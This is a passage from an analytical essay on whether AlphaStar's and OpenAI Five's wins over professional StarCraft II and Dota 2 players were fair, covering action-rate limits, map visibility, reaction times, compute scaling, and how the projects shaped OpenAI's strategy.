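| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

A rate of 600 APM is ten actions a second, so the limit allows 50 actions in five seconds. An agent could keep up that rate for ten seconds if it then paused for five. It could also take all 50 actions in the first half of a five-second period and wait for the rest, which would satisfy the limit while reaching 1,200 APM during the burst.

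The method of counting raised the displayed peaks further. DeepMind's limits applied to the agent's own actions, but as DeepMind later explained, one agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, and can add up to three to the in-game count. Fifty agent actions in five seconds could therefore appear as 150, or 1,800 APM. The peaks that viewers saw don't show that AlphaStar broke the limits, which were loose enough to allow superhuman bursts.

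DeepMind had consulted professional players about AlphaStar's limits. But a professional's actions per minute include many commands that achieve nothing, while AlphaStar could use the same number of actions to give precise orders in a battle.

### Korzekwa's replay study

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts tried to measure how much this mattered. Korzekwa used replay files, which store every command, so anyone can rerun a game and see what each player did.

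The second game against Komincz shows why raw APM misleads. AlphaStar was slower by this measure, averaging 180 APM to Komincz's 270 and reaching 495 in its fastest five seconds to his 615. Both averages are lower than DeepMind's, which covered more than one game, so it is safer to compare the players within one set of measurements.

Komincz reached 615 APM early in the game by alternately selecting workers and the main building, mostly without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached 495 APM, or about 41 actions in five seconds, during the battle that probably won it the game. It steered its units around dangerous positions, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies, and used a special ability to lift other enemies off the ground and disable them. Meanwhile, it kept production going at its base.

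Even useful commands can be easy for a human to give quickly. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Joona "Serral" Sotala made 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them repeated an order to produce a unit, which a player can do by holding down a key. In a small test, Korzekwa played a game while deliberately adding useless commands, which raised Korzekwa's average from 50 to 130 APM and made no obvious difference to the result.

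To find out how fast professionals are in combat, Korzekwa asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast players and collected 51 tournament replays featuring them. Korzekwa analysed 15, leaving out replays that were too old to open or that repeated players, maps or combinations of races. For each player, Korzekwa recorded the three fastest five-second periods, watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting, and added two to four more periods in which the player clearly was. Korzekwa also examined the five games AlphaStar won against Komincz.

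| Measurement over five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' usual upper range outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win against Komincz | Just under 500 |

Some professionals exceeded 350 actions per minute (APM) in combat, but only while also ordering new units or clicking repeatedly on the same spot. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on fighting alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds, all without misplaced clicks or wasted commands. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won.

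Korzekwa lists several reasons for caution. A few forum users had in effect chosen the sample, and Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, decided which moments counted as combat. The software left out some actions, such as camera movements, and sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters because each period lasted only five seconds. That length was also somewhat arbitrary.

Not all of these problems exaggerate AlphaStar's speed advantage. Choosing exceptionally fast players should have raised the human figures, so a random sample of professionals would probably have shown a wider gap. A more serious problem is that AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, while the human games covered various races, and some units reward rapid control more than others. Even so, the gap between 350 and 500 APM is large, and human players waste more of their actions.

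Speed alone could not have beaten Komincz, however. Earlier StarCraft programs had used tens of thousands of APM and could see the entire map, yet Vinyals and colleagues note that none had beaten even strong amateurs. Irpan adds that controlling units well takes many quick decisions about when to attack or retreat. AlphaStar probably needed both its judgement and its speed, so DeepMind's conclusion in January was too strong. Its evidence was average APM and tests of a different interface, neither of which measured how AlphaStar would have fared fighting at human speed.

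### The whole-map view

A person playing StarCraft II sees one screen of the map in detail and has to move the camera to see the rest. In the ten games it won against Wünsch and Komincz, AlphaStar received a list of all visible units anywhere on the map, with their properties. This was something like playing with the camera zoomed extremely far out, though enemy units beyond the sight of its own forces stayed hidden.

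This meant AlphaStar spent no actions on looking around and could direct fights in different places at once. In the fourth game against Komincz, according to Irpan, AlphaStar attacked with Stalkers from three sides and wore down a group of Immortals, which normally defeat Stalkers. The list also included cloaked units, which a person can detect only as a faint shimmer. When Komincz sent cloaked Dark Templars, AlphaStar began building units that could reveal them the moment they came into range.

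DeepMind responded to such concerns by pointing out that AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. But that figure only measures shifts in where AlphaStar acted. AlphaStar kept receiving information about all the battles, while a person who looks at one loses sight of the others.

DeepMind then trained an agent with a camera restriction, which gave it a limited view much like a person's. For comparison, it trained another agent with the whole-map view for the same seven days. The camera agent was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings, scoring above 7,000 points, but it then lost the live exhibition game to Komincz.

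Rock Paper Shotgun stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa suggests that the agent may have lost because it struggled with the camera or needed more training, or that the earlier agents may have had the same weaknesses but Komincz didn't find them in time.

There is some evidence for each. The camera agent seemed less willing to split its forces and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for half as long as the agents that beat Komincz 5–0. Those agents won 94% of their training games against the ones that faced Wünsch, which had trained for about as long as the camera agent. But DeepMind rated the camera agent roughly level with the agents that beat Komincz, which complicates that comparison.

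Komincz won the exhibition by repeatedly exploiting the agent's poor response to harassment. Agents in the league learned to defend only against tactics that other agents used, so the earlier agents might have been just as vulnerable. AlphaStar's later games against the public make this more plausible. Korzekwa found replays in which it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous passages, or stuck with a failing plan.

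One game can't separate these explanations, because even an agent that wins 80% of its games could lose any one of them. Vinyals and colleagues later made a more controlled comparison, using agents that had only imitated human games. Against a program built into StarCraft II, the agent without a camera restriction won 96% of its games and the one with the restriction won 87%, so the restriction roughly tripled the loss rate. Further training might have reduced the difference, but a limited view clearly made the game harder.

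### The tighter limits of October 2019

DeepMind worked with professional players and Blizzard employees to develop new conditions for the version that reached Grandmaster. The agent had to view the game through the in-game camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind and that removing those limits changes the game.

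AlphaStar's new limit of 22 actions every five seconds was 44% of the 50 allowed in January, and equals 264 actions a minute. Each camera movement counted toward the 22, although StarCraft II doesn't include them in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer periods also kept the average rate reasonable.

The new cap was less strict than "264 a minute" suggests. If each agent action added three to the game's counter, 22 of them would appear as 66 in five seconds, or 792 APM. The cap also covered only "non-duplicate" actions, so repeated commands apparently didn't use up the allowance. AlphaStar's actual play is therefore a better guide to its speed than the cap. Vinyals and colleagues report effective actions per minute, a StarCraft II measure meant to leave out wasted commands, for both AlphaStar and human players on Battle.net. In the table, the "rare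 peak" is the rate each player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race and player | Average | Rare peak | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran, humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss, humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg, humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's peak actions per minute (APM) were well below the human peaks, but its average APM was slightly higher than the human average with every race. The human maximum of 4,166 APM probably came from someone holding down a key, since Korzekwa notes that a suitably adjusted keyboard can produce 6,000 APM. Comparing maximums therefore makes AlphaStar look slower than it was.

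Korzekwa looked at games from the summer of 2019 and found some independent evidence that the new limits worked. Players had published dozens of replays of games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. In the ones Korzekwa checked, the fastest bursts reached about 380 APM and did not occur in combat. However, Korzekwa did not analyze these games as fully as the January ones, and DeepMind was still testing different stages of the system.

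AlphaStar also kept some physical advantages. It could select any set of its units wherever they were, while people assign units to numbered groups in advance. It could aim more precisely than a person outside its camera view, though less precisely within it. Its reactions were not especially fast. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could respond late to a surprise.

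AlphaStar did not use numbered groups, which helped people recognise it. Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts games, beat an opponent that behaved strangely and saw from the replay that it had never used them. AlphaStar was meant to play anonymously on Battle.net, so Vinyals and colleagues stopped their test of a half-trained version early because players had identified it after 50 games. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts.

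Wünsch called the new conditions "very fair" and said AlphaStar's control was precise but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He knew the game and had played against the January version, but his judgment was not independent, because he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the *Nature* paper.

AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster with all three races under these conditions. Its best rating, 6,275, was well below the 7,000 that DeepMind had estimated for the January agents. The tighter limits may have weakened it, or the January estimates may have been too high, since they came from games against other programs. The later agents also had a harder task because they had to play on several maps and against three races.

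Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the speed limit affected agents in their simplified setting. An agent with the standard limit reached a rating of 1,540. Halving the limit to 11 actions in five seconds barely changed the rating (1,536), but cutting it to a tenth of the standard limit lowered the rating to 1,145. Loosening the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411 when the limit was doubled and 1,392 when it was removed. The researchers suggest that the faster agents spent too much of their training refining their control of individual units and too little learning varied strategies.

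This is good evidence that AlphaStar could become strong without superhuman speed. It doesn't show how much speed helped in January, because the test agents played other programs, which had no human limitations. A burst of 500 actions per minute may give an agent little advantage over a program that can respond as quickly, but a large one over a person.

### The restricted version of Dota 2

Each Dota 2 player controls a single hero for most of the game, so the number of actions a player makes per minute matters less than in StarCraft II. People who questioned the fairness of OpenAI Five's matches focused more on the rules, the information it received and its reaction time.

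The largest restriction was the pool of 17 heroes out of 117, which still applied in the matches against OG. The full pool allows about 2.2 × 10^16 pairings of two five-hero teams, compared with 4.9 million for the reduced pool. Professionals spend years learning how heroes combine and counter one another, and the restriction made much of that knowledge irrelevant. OpenAI Five had trained only on the heroes in its pool. The small pool also let OpenAI compute its estimates for every pairing in advance, which would not have been practical with the full pool.

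Berner and colleagues argue that the limit on heroes was not fundamental. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17. They suggest that a full-sized run might have reached a similar level with about 20% more training. But the experiment covered only early training, when agents are still learning basic skills, and tested every agent on the same five heroes. It doesn't show that OpenAI Five could have beaten OG with the full pool.

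To avoid extra engineering work, OpenAI also removed a power-up (Illusion Rune) and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) that let a player control several units at once. This took away some human strategies, but it may not have favoured OpenAI Five overall, since a machine might have controlled the extra units better than people do.

The scripted purchases were probably a handicap too. Each hero bought its main items in a fixed order, while a human player can change purchases to counter a particular enemy. A simple rule kept each hero supplied with consumables such as healing items. But the scripts drew on guides by experienced players, so OpenAI Five did not have to discover sensible purchases itself.

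Some of the early matches in 2018 had a more questionable rule. Dota 2 normally gave each team one courier, which enemies could kill, but in these matches every player had a separate courier that enemies could not kill, as Canaan and colleagues describe. Players could therefore receive healing items in the field without sharing or protecting a courier. This makes it easier to attack constantly, which was the style OpenAI Five favoured at the time.

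Berner and colleagues list multiple couriers for the matches in June and early August 2018, including the private games against Team Secret, but not for any match from The International onwards. The courier rule therefore weakens the evidence from OpenAI Five's first public win but doesn't affect the evidence from its later win against OG. Between those wins, the organisers of The International set the heroes in advance, and both teams used the same heroes in two of the games against SG Esports. In the two games against OG, the teams selected heroes normally from the reduced pool.

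### Game data and reaction time

OpenAI Five received numbers instead of screen images. These included every visible unit's health, attack strength and exact distance from the hero, and the estimated arrival time of some projectiles. A person has to click on a unit to see some of this and judge distances by eye. Berner and colleagues tried to exclude anything a human player could not find out, and they left out a few things that a human could, but OpenAI Five still had all its information at once.

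Canaan and colleagues quote an article on the website Motherboard that called these advantages "basically cheating" and compared OpenAI Five to a team with programmable mice and telepathy. The telepathy comparison has some basis, because the five copies of the network shared nearly all their inputs and OpenAI added a connection that combined part of their processed information at each step. Human teammates have to speak or signal to share what they notice.

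OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. It received four frames at a time and computed its action while the next four ran, so it responded five to eight frames after an event, depending on when the event happened. At 30 frames a second, that is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with a midpoint of 217.

The average difference of 33 milliseconds understates OpenAI Five's advantage. People achieve 250 milliseconds in controlled tests, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that reactions in a real Dota game are probably slower. Players in a game have to notice an event among many others, recognise it and choose a response, instead of waiting for one expected signal as they do in a test. OpenAI Five reacted just as quickly whatever else was happening.

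According to Irpan, one of the human players in the August 2018 match chose the hero Axe, planning to teleport next to enemies and trap them. The plan failed because each time Axe came into range, OpenAI Five instantly cast "hex", a spell that briefly disables its target. OpenAI had said that the system reacted in about 250 milliseconds, within human limits. A good player might manage such a response once, especially if they expected the attack, but nobody would expect a person to do it every time. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, similarly pointed to interrupted spells and coordinated attacks that seemed impossible for people despite the system's supposedly human reaction time.

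Berner and colleagues acknowledge the differences in information but "do not believe they introduce significant bias" in comparisons with people. They offer no experiment to support this. They thought training from screen images would take too much compute, but they could have hidden some of the information until the agent used an action to get it, much as DeepMind did with the camera. Restricting the view made a measurable difference in DeepMind's test, although StarCraft II players have to attend to distant places more than Dota 2 players do.

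A weaker version of OpenAI's claim is easier to defend: OpenAI Five's reaction times and complete information were not enough to guarantee a win. The public team that beat it ten times in a row faced both advantages and won by avoiding the large fights where they helped most. These advantages may still have decided close fights against OG, and no published test measures how often.

### An implied promise of human-like play

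Irpan attributes the anger at AlphaStar to the expectations DeepMind had set. DeepMind truthfully said that AlphaStar's average APM was below that of professionals and that the company had consulted players about the limits. But viewers took this to mean that AlphaStar would play like a very good human. When it controlled its Stalkers in a way no person could, they felt that DeepMind had broken an unspoken agreement. Irpan thinks the complaint about hex had the same cause, because OpenAI had also described its system's reactions as human.

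Irpan goes further, claiming that people would not have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of actions per minute throughout and DeepMind had never described its speed as human. That is hard to test. Earlier StarCraft programs played at such speeds without causing a comparable dispute, but they lost to good players, so people had little reason to object. Some viewers would surely have objected to any machine that beat professionals by clicking faster.

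The argument about expectations also explains why viewers felt misled, but it doesn't settle whether the match was fair. If DeepMind had announced that AlphaStar would fight at superhuman speed, viewers would have had less reason to feel misled, but Komincz would have faced the same opponent.

Irpan thought the result still mattered despite the unfairness. Before January 2019, nobody knew whether a program could beat a StarCraft II professional even with unlimited speed. To find out whether AlphaStar depended on its control of Stalkers, Irpan proposed tighter speed limits, perhaps over periods as short as one second. DeepMind partly met this proposal when it tightened the limits in October 2019.

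### Whether a completely fair match is possible

Canaan and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove every unfair difference. They distinguish seven ways a contest can favour one side. The table gives examples, mostly from the StarCraft II and Dota 2 matches.

| Kind of fairness | What the two sides should share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information | AlphaStar's whole-map view |
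| Output | The same ways of acting | Precise orders without a mouse |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | Up to 200 years of StarCraft for one AlphaStar agent |
| Knowledge | The same prepared material | OpenAI's estimates for every pairing of heroes |
| Compute | The same computing power | No agreed way to compare a brain with a processor |
| Psychological | The same emotions and fatigue | Only the humans could be nervous or tired |
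| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | A person expects fire to be dangerous |

Removing one difference between a program and a human player usually leaves others. A program that had to learn from screen images could still judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy was within range, and a person would still recognise unfamiliar objects more easily. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a match could be completely fair only if the artificial player were essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. They also argue that success in a single game can never show that a system has human-level intelligence.

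They are probably right about complete fairness, but few questions about the matches require it. Matches between people aren't completely fair either, since one player may have practised more or handle pressure better. Canaan and colleagues observe that spectators may call such an advantage unfair in a machine but praise it as skill in a person. Someone who wants to know whether AlphaStar made better decisions than a professional can ignore its 200 years of practice, because practice is how a player learns to make good decisions. Its speed and view of the map matter much more, since they can help it win without making better decisions. These advantages are also easier to limit and measure, as the changes between January and October 2019 show.

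Vinyals and colleagues likewise acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. Which differences matter also depends on what someone wants to learn from a match. Canaan and colleagues point out that acting quickly and having access to more information than a person could process may be valuable in practical uses of AI. Someone assessing what a machine can accomplish would count the speed that made AlphaStar an unfair opponent for Komincz as part of its ability.

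## What did the results show about scaling up reinforcement learning?

OpenAI Five learned with PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI had already published and tried on much easier tasks. OpenAI attributed the system's wins at Dota 2 to scaling, which means improving a system with more computation, data or parameters rather than a new algorithm. If that explanation is right, the same methods might do other difficult things once someone pays for enough computation.

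When OpenAI announced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally expected games this long to need fundamentally new methods. PPO worked without them, even when rewards came as much as 12 minutes after a decision.

### How much computation OpenAI Five used

Researchers often measure training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. The final agent had trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

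Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five's network was 20 times as large as that of the 2016 AlphaGo and took 25 times as long to train. Each update of the network used a batch of recorded steps 50 to 150 times as large as AlphaGo's. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) each handled 1,920 steps of play, for a batch of 2,949,120 steps.

By then, the 2016 AlphaGo was a modest standard for computation, since AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned Go without human games, had probably used more than OpenAI Five. The table compares OpenAI Five with estimates from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which the company considered correct to within a factor of two or three. The AlphaGo Zero figure is calculated from OpenAI's statement that training the system took more than 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet.

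| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Recognising objects in photographs | 0.0058 |
| Transformer (2017) | Translation | 0.089 |
| Neural Machine Translation (2016) | Translation | 79 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | 770 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | About 1,700 or more |

The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used roughly 1/8,700 of the computation that OpenAI Five did. OpenAI listed it among several important results that had needed little computation. Progress in those years was therefore possible without large amounts of computation, and using more doesn't by itself show what the extra computation achieved.

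### The Rerun experiment

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final rules, network and settings. Its training involved no surgery or false starts. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original total, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

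Berner and colleagues date Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also say that it took two months. Two months fits their other figures better. OpenAI Five averaged about 4.3 petaflop/s over its 180 days, on between one and three times as many machines as Rerun. Rerun would have averaged 2.5 petaflop/s over two months but 6 petaflop/s over 25 days, which is implausible for the smaller set of machines.

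Rerun is good evidence that the method worked reliably, since OpenAI, at least, could repeat a result first reached through ten months of patches and lucky accidents. But Rerun also shows that total computation is a poor guide to skill, since the weaker agent had used five times as much. Most of the original 770 petaflop/s-days had in effect gone into finding out what to train and how.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* later counted Rerun as a fivefold gain in efficiency within three months. It also estimated that, a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computation to reach the same level at Go. The Dota 2 figure is generous because the original agent spent much of its training on older versions of the game and with fewer actions under its control, so the two agents were not trained on the same task.

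Starting from scratch after each major change would have been a poor strategy during the project. Berner and colleagues roughly estimate that training a new agent after each of the twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months. If each run had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaflop/s-days. They acknowledge that in practice they would have made fewer changes.

### What faster training cost

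Doubling the number of machines lets a developer double the batch. In the ideal case, called linear speedup, training then takes half as long. The bill stays the same, because twice as many machines run for half the time.

OpenAI tested this in small runs that covered about the first week of training. The researchers counted how many updates an agent needed to reach a given skill rating, and divided the count for the standard batch by the count for the larger one. Going from 123,000 steps per batch to 983,000, about eight times as many, made training about 2.5 times as fast. The cost of reaching the same skill therefore rose by a factor of

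8 / 2.5 = 3.2

Rerun used the larger batch and took two months. Berner and colleagues would have expected it to take five months with the smaller batch, but on an eighth of the machines. If the small runs are a fair guide, OpenAI used about three times as much machine time to get the result three months sooner.

The same figures give a rough estimate for smaller increases. Since 2.5 is about 8^0.44, each doubling of the machines would make training 1.36 times as fast but use 1.47 times as much machine time. Halving the training time would take nearly five times as many machines.

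Increasing the batch size has diminishing returns because each update follows an average over the recorded play. More play makes the average more accurate, but once the direction of the update is clear, further examples add little. Harder problems usually give noisier averages, so larger batches should help more later in training. The measured speedup did appear to grow with skill, and the researchers had not adjusted other settings, such as the size of each update, to suit each batch size. The factor of 3.2 may therefore be too high for a whole run.

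Greg Brockman described a simpler relationship between compute and skill when he testified in 2026 in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he said that the first Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the AI "got 2x better" each time. He was describing the early one-on-one bot, and "2x better" has no obvious meaning in Dota 2. If a bot goes from winning half its games to winning nearly all of them, no one can say how many times better it has become. The batch-size test is better evidence, and it shows clear gains that took increasing amounts of compute.

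Scaling up also depended on fresh data. Using each recorded step two or three times slowed training by about half, and using each step eight times sometimes prevented the agent from learning to play competently at all. Data that was a few minutes out of date also slowed training noticeably. Berner and colleagues conclude that in early training the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of computation, so scale explains only part of the results. The researchers suggest that their methods could master any continuous contest between two sides, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run at once. A video game meets that condition easily, but most work outside games has no simulator that is as accurate and needs as little computation.

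### Computation as the engine of AI progress

OpenAI had already made a general case for the importance of computation. *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, six weeks before the company announced OpenAI Five, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The largest runs grew 300,000-fold over a period in which Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip manufacturing, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Faster chips explained only part of this growth. OpenAI argued that most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

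OpenAI expected cost to limit the growth in computation eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to assume that the growth would stop soon. It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". OpenAI had therefore publicly connected growing computation with the need for safety work a year before OpenAI Five's match against OG.

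Readers disagreed about what the trend meant. *On AI and Compute* says it seemed at first to be evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. But the same numbers support a gloomier view of progress, since each advance since 2012 had needed many times more computation than the last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) pointed out that growth this fast would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If a $5 million machine grew tenfold each year, it would cost $500 billion after five years, unless chips became much cheaper.

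Growth in training computation did slow. Two versions of AlphaGo from 2017 had made the end of the trend look especially steep, and no published system clearly used more computation than AlphaGo Zero until language models did in 2020 or 2021, depending on the estimate. OpenAI Five was very large for its time but did not set a record, so someone who followed only computation would have seen nothing new in it.

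The best-known statement of the broader idea, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), appeared a month before the OG match. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes their program. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he did not mention Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

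The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had remained essential, and that people had moved it into the design of the networks. Sutton had conceded something similar about vision, where successful networks have a few built-in assumptions about how images work.

Both game systems only partly fit Sutton's pattern. OpenAI Five relied on a general learning algorithm and a great deal of computation, but its developers also wrote the rewards and scripted the item purchases. AlphaStar needed human games to get started. Human knowledge helped both systems, as Sutton says it does in the short run. His more important claim is that such knowledge holds a system back later, and neither project ran long enough without it to test that. The closest thing to evidence is Brockman's admission that more training would not fix OpenAI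 Five's scripted decisions.

### Whether AlphaStar could reason about causes

DeepMind's *Nature* paper set off an argument about whether more computation could supply everything AlphaStar lacked. The argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. The post that began it, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), praised DeepMind for getting reinforcement learning to work in so large a game, but said this was not much of a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

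AlphaStar had a few solid opening plans for each race and carried them out superbly, but it hardly adapted them to its opponent. In one game it trapped its own units by surrounding them with factories. It was playing Terran, a race that can lift its buildings out of the way, but it instead destroyed one and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out.

The post attributes these faults to a lack of reasoning such as "if I did X, the opponent could do Y, so I had better do something else". League training can produce the same choice without this reasoning. If one agent discovers Y, agents that do X start to lose, and ones that do something else replace them. Covering as many strategies this way as people consider would take more computation than even DeepMind could afford. The post also claims that known forms of RL could never produce genuine causal reasoning, only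 a policy that makes the same choices as an agent that reasons.

Each step can be challenged. The description of AlphaStar's play is the best supported, although the factory game came from a version partway through training. Other viewers pointed out that AlphaStar did scout. On a broadcast, Oriol Vinyals and Dario Wünsch showed it checking for particular buildings, though they agreed that it was worse at scouting than at other things. AlphaStar then won four of its five exhibition games against Joona Sotala. The post's author withdrew an earlier suspicion that DeepMind had given up, but saw the same weaknesses in the new games. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Sotala had moved on to a stronger army. Another player at the same event won seven of ten games against it and seemed to have worked out how it played.

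Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, disputed the claim that RL can never produce causal reasoning. He saw causal reasoning as another type of computation, which training could eventually find by making small improvements to a network. His example was AlphaZero, whose network can play Go without searching ahead at about the level of Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo beat in 2015. The network also copes with positions that never came up in training. Christiano asked how this differs from the reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacked.

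Another reader answered that AlphaZero's network learned from the results of a search through possible moves and replies, so its training in effect supplied the conclusions of "if I do this, they do that" reasoning. StarCraft II has too many possible actions and too much hidden information for that kind of search. Christiano replied that search in training mainly reduces the computation needed, perhaps by a factor of ten, and doesn't enable a kind of thought that would otherwise be impossible.

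The two sides were surprisingly close on how expensive RL would be. Christiano also expected RL on its own to take a very long time to find general reasoning. He noted that AlphaStar had been expensive to train even though, by his figure, its policy had only about 80 million parameters. He guessed that existing methods would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters to compete with a person. For him, the practical questions were how large the network had to be and whether it could avoid most of the RL by copying people.

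Christiano had the stronger argument on the principle. If two agents make the same choices in every situation, no game can show that only one of them "genuinely" reasons, and the choices are what matter to anyone worried about what AI might do. The post is stronger as an account of AlphaStar in 2019, when a player who had a few games to experiment could find situations that AlphaStar had never learned to handle. Some readers also thought the post drew the wrong conclusion from its own praise. They reasoned that the real world has even more possible situations than StarCraft II, so getting RL to work in a very large game is progress towards AGI even if something else is missing.

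François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related objection in November 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task with enough training or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well a system would learn something new. OpenAI Five, for example, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by OpenAI's count, yet it could play only 17 heroes and lost ten games in a row to one team's strategy. Chollet's objection is compatible with the scaling explanation because it concerns what scaling produced, which in 2019 was a separate, very expensive skill for each game.

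### What OpenAI learned from the project

The Dota project changed how OpenAI's leaders thought about computation before it produced any public win. Much of the evidence comes from emails in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which the company published during its legal dispute with Musk, a co-founder and early funder. The emails are a partial record because OpenAI chose which ones to include, but they were written at the time and show what the founders were telling each other.

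In February 2016, about three weeks before the Lee match, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top researchers. In a June 2017 update, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Each Dota experiment was then using more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the experiments covered only the one-on-one game and used very small networks. The five-player game would need experiments at least ten times as large. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

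A month later Sutskever proposed in an email that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5–6 million. He believed that AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware. He thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they could run the right experiments in seven to ten days. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem. Neither had happened by the summer of 2020, so confidence in scaling went well beyond what the Dota results could support.

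On 11 August 2017, the evening the bot beat Dendi, Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The readable part of the email doesn't mention Dota, and OpenAI blacked out a passage just before those words, but the timing makes it very likely that he meant the win. Musk had the idea before the win. A month earlier, after a meeting about buying computer hardware, Brockman had reported Musk's view that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. The win seems to have settled when to act on a plan the founders were already discussing.

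The founders then fell out over who would control the new company, and Musk left the board in February 2018. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a federal jury sided with OpenAI in the dispute in 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. His lawyers' account of 2017 agrees with OpenAI's about the cost of the game. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, they said that OpenAI needed still more computation for Dota and that Musk called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get it at a discount.

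In January 2018, Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI had a credible path to AGI through self-play among competing agents, which had been "validated by Dota and AlphaGo". He wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, project members also discussed chips that would resemble a brain, with memory next to each artificial neuron. In the email, Brockman also called for increasing effort on safety and predicted that OpenAI would solve it "at least in broad strokes" within three years.

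OpenAI changed its legal form in March 2019 to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. It created a company, controlled by the original non-profit, that could pay investors capped returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first group. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computation. It linked the word "experienced" to its post on OpenAI Five and "firsthand" to its post on GPT-2, its February 2019 language model.

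The announcement came a month before the match against OG, so that win can't have caused the change. The experience of building the system mattered instead. The investment was in making AI more capable, and safety was one of three areas of work for a staff of about 100. The Dota project may therefore have moved a lot of money into AI without a corresponding amount going to safety.

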